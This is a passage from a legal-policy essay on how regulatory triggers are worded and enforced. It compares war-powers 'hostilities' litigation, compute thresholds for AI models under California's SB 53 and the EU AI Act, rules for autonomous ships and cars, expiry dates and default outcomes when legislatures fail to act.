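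To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose that 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A compute threshold covers 70 percent of the dangerous models and 5 percent of the harmless ones. A capability test flags 80 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Assume also that the two measures err independently.

| Rule | Dangerous models covered (of 20) | Harmless models covered (of 980) | Tests needed |
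|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 14 | 49 | 0 |
| Test alone | 16 | 98 | 1,000 |
| Either one | about 19 | about 142 | 937 |
| Both | about 11 | about 5 | 63 |
| Lower compute threshold, then the test | about 15 | about 29 | 313 |

Accepting either condition misses about one dangerous model, while requiring both misses about nine. But accepting either also brings 142 harmless models under the law, instead of five. If the duty is to send a two-page notice, the added burden is trivial. If it is a million-dollar audit, companies would spend $142 million examining harmless models. So "any of these" suits light duties and dangers that would do serious harm if missed. "All of these" suits heavy duties, provided that the regulated party cannot easily avoid one of the conditions.

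The mistakes would not be independent. A model that stays below the compute threshold because it depends on inference compute may also score badly on a test that allows too little of it. Both measures would then miss the same model, so accepting either would help less than it does in the table. Conditions that fail for different reasons, such as a capability test and a count of users, work best together.

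Section 395 sensibly combines the two approaches. An operation must meet every basic condition about who carries it out and against whom, which excludes routine work. Any one of the listed risks is then enough to require notice, so planners cannot avoid giving it merely because the operation is unlikely to provoke retaliation.

### An early proxy followed by a test of substance

Using compute as a first filter and then testing the models that pass is equivalent to the "both" row of the table, because nobody tests a model below the compute threshold. This cuts the number of tests from 1,000 to 63, but it also misses any model that the filter wrongly excludes.

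One way to reduce those mistakes is to set the first threshold much lower than would make sense if crossing it brought heavy duties. In the last row, a lower compute threshold covers 95 percent of the dangerous models and 30 percent of the harmless ones before testing. The combined rule then finds about 15 of the 20 dangerous models, almost as many as testing every model would find, with less than a third of the tests. Most developers that cross the lower threshold would only have to send a notice and have their models tested.

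The other way is to let regulators cover models that fall below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model under the AI Act after considering its test results, size, energy use and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to models that don't meet the numerical criteria. The Commission could therefore act on a model that became dangerous through inference compute, if someone noticed the danger.

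The same approach would suit automated decisions. An early condition that is easy to check could be that an organization uses software to score people for jobs, loans or benefits, whether or not an employee signs the result. The organization would have to keep records and periodically mix in cases with known answers to test its reviewers. Heavier duties, such as an independent audit, would follow if the records showed that reviewers missed most of the software's errors or that the decisions were often wrong. A company could use these records to prove that its reviewers were careful, but a nominal reviewer's signature would not reduce its duties.

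In war powers, the early proxy could be an order to use force beyond self-defense, which would require notice to Congress. The 60-day clock would then start if the force killed people or caused serious physical destruction, even if the victims could not fight back. For the sentries, notice would be due when the military installed them with permission to fire, and the clock would start if they killed someone. Brief rescues would require notice but would normally end long before the deadline.

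A strike described as self-defense might involve no such order, so the killing alone would have to start the 60-day clock, even without prior notice. Otherwise the rule would again require both conditions, and a president could avoid it by relabeling the order. A Stuxnet-type operation would remain the hardest case because a public vote on day 60 would expose it. Congress could reasonably require only confidential notice for small covert sabotage, and a vote only when the expected damage was comparable to that of a bombing campaign.

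## Who interprets, updates and enforces a trigger

A well-drafted trigger can cover drones, nominal reviewers and small but capable AI models, and still fail because the people it should restrain decide what its words mean. A trigger has no effect until someone decides that its condition is met, and an overseen party with that job will usually prefer the reading that leaves it unrestricted. Better wording doesn't help unless someone else can correct that reading in time.

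The first step is hard to dispute. The second is usually true, but the wording limits which readings a lawyer can defend in public. President Trump conceded that hostilities with Iran had begun, although his administration had denied that the boat strikes were hostilities. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the third step, and who can correct a reading varies greatly between a war, an AI model and a ship.

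### How presidents classify their own operations

In practice, nobody outside the executive branch starts the 60-day clock. Trump submitted his first report on Iran, on March 2, 2026, as "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution and did not name the hostilities trigger. Anderson (2026) explains in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that this familiar wording may let an administration claim later that it reported under one of the triggers that don't start the clock.

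Trump gave up that option in his letter of May 1, but other classifications followed. On May 5 Defense Secretary Hegseth described Project Freedom, a naval operation to protect merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, as "separate and distinct" from the war. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said American forces there would shoot only if shot at first. That fits an older executive position that forces defending themselves on a lawful mission have not been introduced into hostilities. Anderson points out that one would expect new 48-hour reports if these were new operations, but the administration had not publicly filed any. Treating the operation as new helped it escape the old deadline, but doing so consistently might have started another.

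The Reagan administration was similarly flexible. It presented its clashes with Iran to Congress as separate incidents, but the United States defended its attacks before the International Court of Justice as a response to a "recurring pattern" of Iranian attacks, as Just Security notes.

Objections from members of Congress do not start the clock either. A letter published by Sen. Kaine's office disputed that the ceasefire had stopped the clock, but the administration kept its view.

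Anderson thinks the statute still has some effect, because presidents adjust the pace and scope of their operations to fit their legal arguments. Stretching those arguments too far would make a lawsuit more likely and lose them support in Congress when they need money. He is probably right that a president who didn't care about the time limit would not bother with such arguments. But when large strikes resumed in July, the administration announced a new 60-day window, so the limit cannot be very strong.

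### *Crockett*, *Lowry* and *Campbell*

Courts could correct a president's reading, but they have nearly always declined to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Litigation Initiated by Members of Congress* counts eight suits, seven of which ended without a ruling on the merits. In the eighth, the court decided only whether Congress's authorization of force against Iraq was constitutional.

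In *Crockett v. Reagan*, 29 members of Congress sued over the deployment of at least 56 American military personnel to El Salvador during its civil war. The government described the personnel as trainers who stayed away from combat. The members alleged that the personnel were helping to plan operations, and cited a news report that the Pentagon had tentatively classified the whole country as a hostile-fire area, then reversed the decision for "policy reasons".

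Judge Joyce Hens Green dismissed the case in 1982 in her *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. She reasoned that a court lacked the resources and expertise to determine what a few dozen soldiers were doing in a foreign war, let alone the exact day hostilities had begun. She allowed that some cases would be easier, since it would be "absurd" for a court to find no hostilities after 50,000 American deaths in a war like Vietnam. That exception depends on American losses, so a campaign fought remotely might never be obvious enough for a court to recognize as hostilities, however many people it killed.

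Green also made the clock depend more heavily on the president. The clock starts once a report "is required to be submitted", even if the president files nothing, but Green read that phrase to mean a report that Congress or a court had required. She reasoned that a report lets any member force a debate through fast-track procedures. Without one, Congress might never discuss the operation, yet its failure to act could force a withdrawal. She found no sign that anyone in 1973 had considered this possibility. But on her reading, a president can keep the clock from starting by filing nothing. She wrote that the deadline was meant to make the president seek approval, yet her reading shifts that burden back to Congress whenever a president denies that there are hostilities.

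The facts were much less of an obstacle in *Lowry v. Reagan*. In 1987, 110 members of the House sued over the Persian Gulf, where American warships were escorting Kuwaiti tankers and had fired on an Iranian ship laying mines. The members relied on official government accounts, which they argued the government could not dispute. Judge Revercomb's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* still dismissed the case. Congress had considered several bills on the subject without settling it, so he thought the members' real dispute was with their colleagues. He also feared that a finding of hostilities would contradict the executive's claim to be neutral in the war between Iran and Iraq. An appeals court threw out the case in October 1988 because the two countries had agreed to a ceasefire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

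In *Campbell v. Clinton*, 26 members of Congress sued over the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. Ruhl recounts that they lost because they lacked standing, the legal interest a person needs in order to sue. The appeals court noted that Congress could have passed a law forbidding the campaign. But under section 5(b) of the War Powers Resolution, opponents should not have needed such a law, because the House had failed to authorize the air war in a 213 to 213 vote.

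These courts all left open the possibility of reviewing some wars. In 1990, before the Gulf War, Judge Harold Greene accepted that a court could stop an unauthorized war at the request of members of Congress, but found the case before him premature because Congress as a whole had not acted.

The judges disagreed about what Congress would have to do first. Green wrote that a court could step in if Congress passed a resolution for withdrawal and the president ignored it. Revercomb, writing after *INS v. Chadha*, gave the example of a joint resolution, which a president can veto. The Iran resolution that both houses passed in June 2026 fits Green's description but not Revercomb's, because it never went to Trump. Revercomb's version is much harder to satisfy because opponents of a war would normally need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto before a court would consider whether the president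 had needed majority approval from Congress.

### The suits over Iran

Anderson gives several reasons why a suit over Iran might do better. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide whether a president's actions violate a statute, even in foreign affairs. Trump also conceded in his letter that hostilities had begun, so a court would not have to define "hostilities" and could focus on whether they had ended and whether the Constitution allows Congress to impose the deadline. According to Just Security, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel accepted in 1980 that Congress generally may impose one.

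Standing to sue is still a serious obstacle. Speakers at the session summarized by Brookings agreed that service members sent to the war would have the strongest claim to standing. But commanders can reassign a soldier who sues, which may end the lawsuit, and professional soldiers have careers to protect. Anderson suggests that states might also have standing. State universities in California and Virginia, for example, may have to refund tuition to students whom the military calls up.

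A majority of the House might also have standing. On July 23, 2026, Representatives John Larson and Gregory Meeks introduced a resolution to make the House sue to enforce the War Powers Resolution (Rep. John Larson's office, *Larson, Meeks File Resolution to Enforce War Powers Resolution in Court*, 2026). Common Dreams reported that it would require Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to start or join the litigation. The resolution needs a majority to pass, and the House does not appear to have sued.

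Private plaintiffs have also sued over the war. On September 24, NIAC Action, an Iranian American advocacy group, asked a federal court in Washington to declare it illegal (Hurowitz, 2026, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump’s Iran War*). The group's claim rests on Congress's constitutional power to declare war, so it need not depend on the statutory meaning of "hostilities". On December 4, *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that NIAC and eight Iranians whose loved ones had died in the war were seeking a similar ruling. A bereaved relative has a much more concrete injury than a legislator who lost a vote, but a judge may still ask how a declaration would remedy it. No court is known to have ruled on the merits of the war, so the 2026 suits have not yet changed the pattern.

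### What AI developers report about themselves

The military announces its boat strikes, so the dispute over the 60-day clock is mainly about what a word means, and improving the clock would require an independent interpreter. AI training compute has a fairly precise definition, but outsiders often can't see how much a developer used. A better compute threshold would therefore need an independent inspector to check that amount.

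Under California's SB 53, each developer determines for itself whether it has crossed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects certain employees who report wrongdoing. But a company that concludes it is below the threshold files nothing, and no state office confirms its figure. As with the missing bias audits in New York, it is hard to tell whether a developer without a safety framework is exempt or breaking the law.

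European law also starts with the developer's own figure but gives the final administrative decision to someone else:

1. The developer notifies the European Commission that its model meets or will meet the threshold.
2. With the notification, it may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If it rejects the argument, the model stays covered.
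4. The Commission can designate a model that nobody notified. Its developer can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest.

If war powers worked this way, a president could argue that a drone campaign was not hostilities, but someone else would decide. The European procedure still depends on the Commission noticing a model that its developer has not reported. A developer found to have kept silent risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

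### Changing the number

An independent regulator can do little with an outdated threshold. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, a rule the Commission makes under powers the legislature has given it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have three months to object and can extend that to six. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, and the term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. So far, the threshold is still 10²⁵.

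The Act gives little guidance on how to choose a new figure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel regularly revise compute limits, using a broad set of capability tests to calibrate them. If a new model matched the scores of last year's model with a third of the compute, for example, the panel might lower a limit of 10²⁵ to about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The proposal is meant to stop dangerous training runs, so the limit would fall as methods improve. The Commission could also use its power to raise the figure, as France and Germany have wanted.

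Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. It must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training if the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. The first recommendations are due in a few weeks, but they will take effect only if the legislature passes a bill. By contrast, the vetoed SB 1047 would have let state officials update its threshold by regulation.

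### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law, but its effect depends on what expires. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act expanded the American government's power to obtain business records, which the government used to collect phone records in bulk. The expanded power was due to expire in 2015, and the government needed votes in Congress to keep it. Congress renewed it only with a ban on the bulk collection. The power lapsed in March 2020, and Congress did not restore it.

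The law on independent counsels, the outside prosecutors who investigated senior American officials, also had an expiry date. It lapsed in 1992, returned in 1994 and expired for good in 1999, after both parties had tired of it. Critics thought the prosecutors had too few limits, and Congress may have been right to let the law go. But the expiry date meant that officials who disliked being investigated did not have to win a repeal vote to end this form of oversight.

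Expiry dates suit grants of power better than limits on power. An authorization for a war should usually expire, so that the president has to return to Congress, but a rule requiring the president to report a war usually should not, because the president could simply wait for the rule to lapse.

### Searching old laws for people

Rule-makers can look for human-based terms before they cause trouble. In 2017, the safety committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, agreed to examine how existing treaties would apply to autonomous ships. It finished in 2021. Reviewers considered four degrees of autonomy, from a crewed ship with some automated functions to one that makes its own decisions. For each degree, they asked whether a provision applied and, if so, whether it prevented such ships from operating, needed amendment or clarification, or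 could stay as it was. They then considered whether the best remedy was an interpretation, an amendment or a new treaty instrument.

The hardest terms included "master", "crew" and "responsible person". Other provisions depended on people in less obvious ways. The collision rules require a lookout "by sight and hearing", which describes human senses. The treaty on seafarers' training covers people serving "on board", so it does not apply to an operator who steers a ship from an office, even though leaving that operator untrained would not serve the treaty's purpose.

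The IMO responded by drafting a separate code for autonomous ships. The drafters agreed that every such ship should have a human master, who need not always be on board. In 2025 the IMO scheduled a voluntary code for adoption in 2026 and a mandatory one to take effect on January 1, 2032. That would be nearly fifteen years after it agreed to start the review.

Britain's review of automated vehicles was faster. The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart worked on it from 2018 to 2022, held three consultations and made 75 recommendations. They separated duties that concern how a car moves, such as obeying speed limits, from those that need a person for other reasons, such as insuring the car or making sure children wear seat belts. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 largely follows that division. When an authorized car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is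 immune from offences arising from how it drives but keeps the other duties. The company behind the system is responsible for the driving. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

Britain therefore decided whom to hold responsible before driverless cars became common, whereas police in San Bruno discovered the problem during a traffic stop. The Act has not been fully tested. The government plans to allow permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

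Companies that wanted to sell autonomous ships and cars had a reason to support both reviews, because human-based terms could have kept their products out of service. Presidents have no such reason to support a review of war powers, because they gain from the human-based reading of "hostilities". A search of existing law is therefore more likely when an old rule blocks a new machine than when the rule doesn't cover the machine.

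A text search also finds a rule's wording more easily than its purpose. Replacing "driver" with "driver or automated system" everywhere would extend rest-break requirements to computers, which don't get tired. For each term, reviewers have to decide whether the concern behind the rule still applies when an automated system replaces the person.

### Should laws name a technology?

Technology-neutral drafting, which describes conduct or results without naming the equipment, is one alternative to constant updating. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses distinguishes several problems that technological change creates for law. A new activity may need its own rule, or an existing rule may become uncertain, cover too much or too little, or become obsolete. Neutral wording helps with only some of these problems. For example, the term "hostilities" names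 no weapon, but its meaning became uncertain once one side could fight from a safe distance.

The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword describes the task as keeping regulation connected to a technology, and reconnecting it when it no longer fits. Britain's law on embryo research is an example. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists later learned to make embryos without fertilization, by putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg. In 2001 a campaign group persuaded a High Court judge that the Act did not cover these embryos. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within weeks. In 2003 the country's highest court held that the original Act had covered them, because Parliament could not sensibly have meant to regulate one kind of embryo and leave a nearly identical kind unregulated.

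The judges in the embryo case extended a rule to a situation its wording did not seem to cover, which Schauer thinks officials are usually reluctant to do. They could do so because a private group was able to bring the question to court. Parliament rewrote the definition in 2008 to include embryos made by other processes. Brownsword recognizes that a gap between law and technology can be useful, because it gives people time to debate what the new rule should be.

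In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), the American law professor Paul Ohm sees an advantage in laws that name a technology. They go out of date, which forces legislators to reconsider them, much as an expiry date does. A neutral law extends an old compromise to new tools without debate. American law on pen registers, devices that record the numbers a telephone dials, shows the danger. Police could use them under a court order that was much easier to get than a search warrant. In 2001 Congress replaced wording about telephone lines with a broad reference to "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", which let police use the same kind of order for internet traffic, where such information may reveal far more.

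Ohm's argument is most convincing for laws that give the government power. When such a law goes out of date, officials have to ask for a new one and explain why they need it, whereas when a restraint goes out of date, officials are freer and the people who want it back have to find the votes. This is a good reason to name the technology in laws that permit surveillance but not in laws that limit war. Many laws both grant and restrain power. A wiretapping law, for example, may forbid wiretapping in general but permit it under a warrant. A legislature could write the ban in such a law broadly and the permission narrowly.

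### The price of flexibility

Officials who can update a trigger can loosen it as well as tighten it. The British minister who may define meaningful human involvement, for example, could use that power to decide whether nominal review counts. A legislature can make loosening harder, perhaps by letting a regulator extend a trigger on its own but requiring a vote to narrow it. The rule may then gradually cover too much, as the American cash-reporting rule does. People also disagree about whether raising or lowering a compute threshold is safer, because a regulator that never raises it could spend most of its time on ordinary models.

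Frequent changes also make planning difficult, as the American rules on overtime pay show. Many salaried office workers have a right to overtime if they earn less than an amount that the Labor Department sets. In 2016 the department tried to raise the amount from $23,660 to $47,476 a year, but a judge blocked the change days before it was due to take effect, when employers had already prepared for it. The next administration set it at $35,568. In 2024 the department began raising it toward $58,656, with automatic updates every three years, and employers prepared again before another judge struck the rule down.

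An AI developer faces a similar risk if a regulator lowers the threshold while a model is in training. The simplest protection is to apply a new threshold only to training runs that start after a fixed date. That gives companies certainty, although some might start a run early to keep the old threshold. A legislature can also set a regular date for changes and require the regulator to give reasons for them. Neither protection is much use if an update takes so long that the model is obsolete before it takes effect.

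### When nobody acts

Legislatures often fail to agree, so what happens by default can matter more than who has the power to decide.

| Rule | If nobody acts | Who needs votes to change the result |
|---|---|---|
| 60-day clock as written | The operation ends | The president, a majority in both houses |
| 60-day clock if the executive denies hostilities | The operation continues | Opponents of the war, two-thirds of both houses |
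| An ordinary German deployment | It does not start | The government, a majority in the Bundestag |
| A new EU compute figure that the Commission has adopted | The new figure applies | Its opponents, a majority of Parliament's members or a qualified majority in the Council |
| California's compute figure after a review | The old figure stays | Supporters of change, majorities in both houses and usually the governor |
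| Section 215 at its expiry date | The government loses a power | Supporters of the power, enough to pass a law |
| The independent counsel law at its expiry date | The oversight ends | Supporters of the oversight, enough to pass a law |

The first two rows describe the same statute, but the executive's classification of the operation changes how much support a president needs to continue a war. Under the clock as written, the president needs majorities in both houses. If the executive decides that the clock doesn't apply to the operation, the president needs only 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto.

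Automatic endings also have drawbacks. Nixon objected in 1973 that the clock would let Congress end an operation by failing to act, and Green notes that the provision was probably the most controversial in the bill. A deadlocked Congress could end a defensible operation, just as it can now allow an indefensible one to continue. The better default depends on which mistake is worse and who can more easily correct it. A president with 60 days, a party in Congress and national attention is much better placed to win a majority than opponents are to win two-thirds.

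The same reasoning favors applying the EU's duties while the Commission considers a developer's objection. A developer that wins will have spent money on tests it did not need, but the prospect of that expense gives it a strong reason to submit its evidence quickly. If the duties applied only after the Commission's decision, the developer would gain from delay, and a dangerous model might be in use before anyone had checked it.
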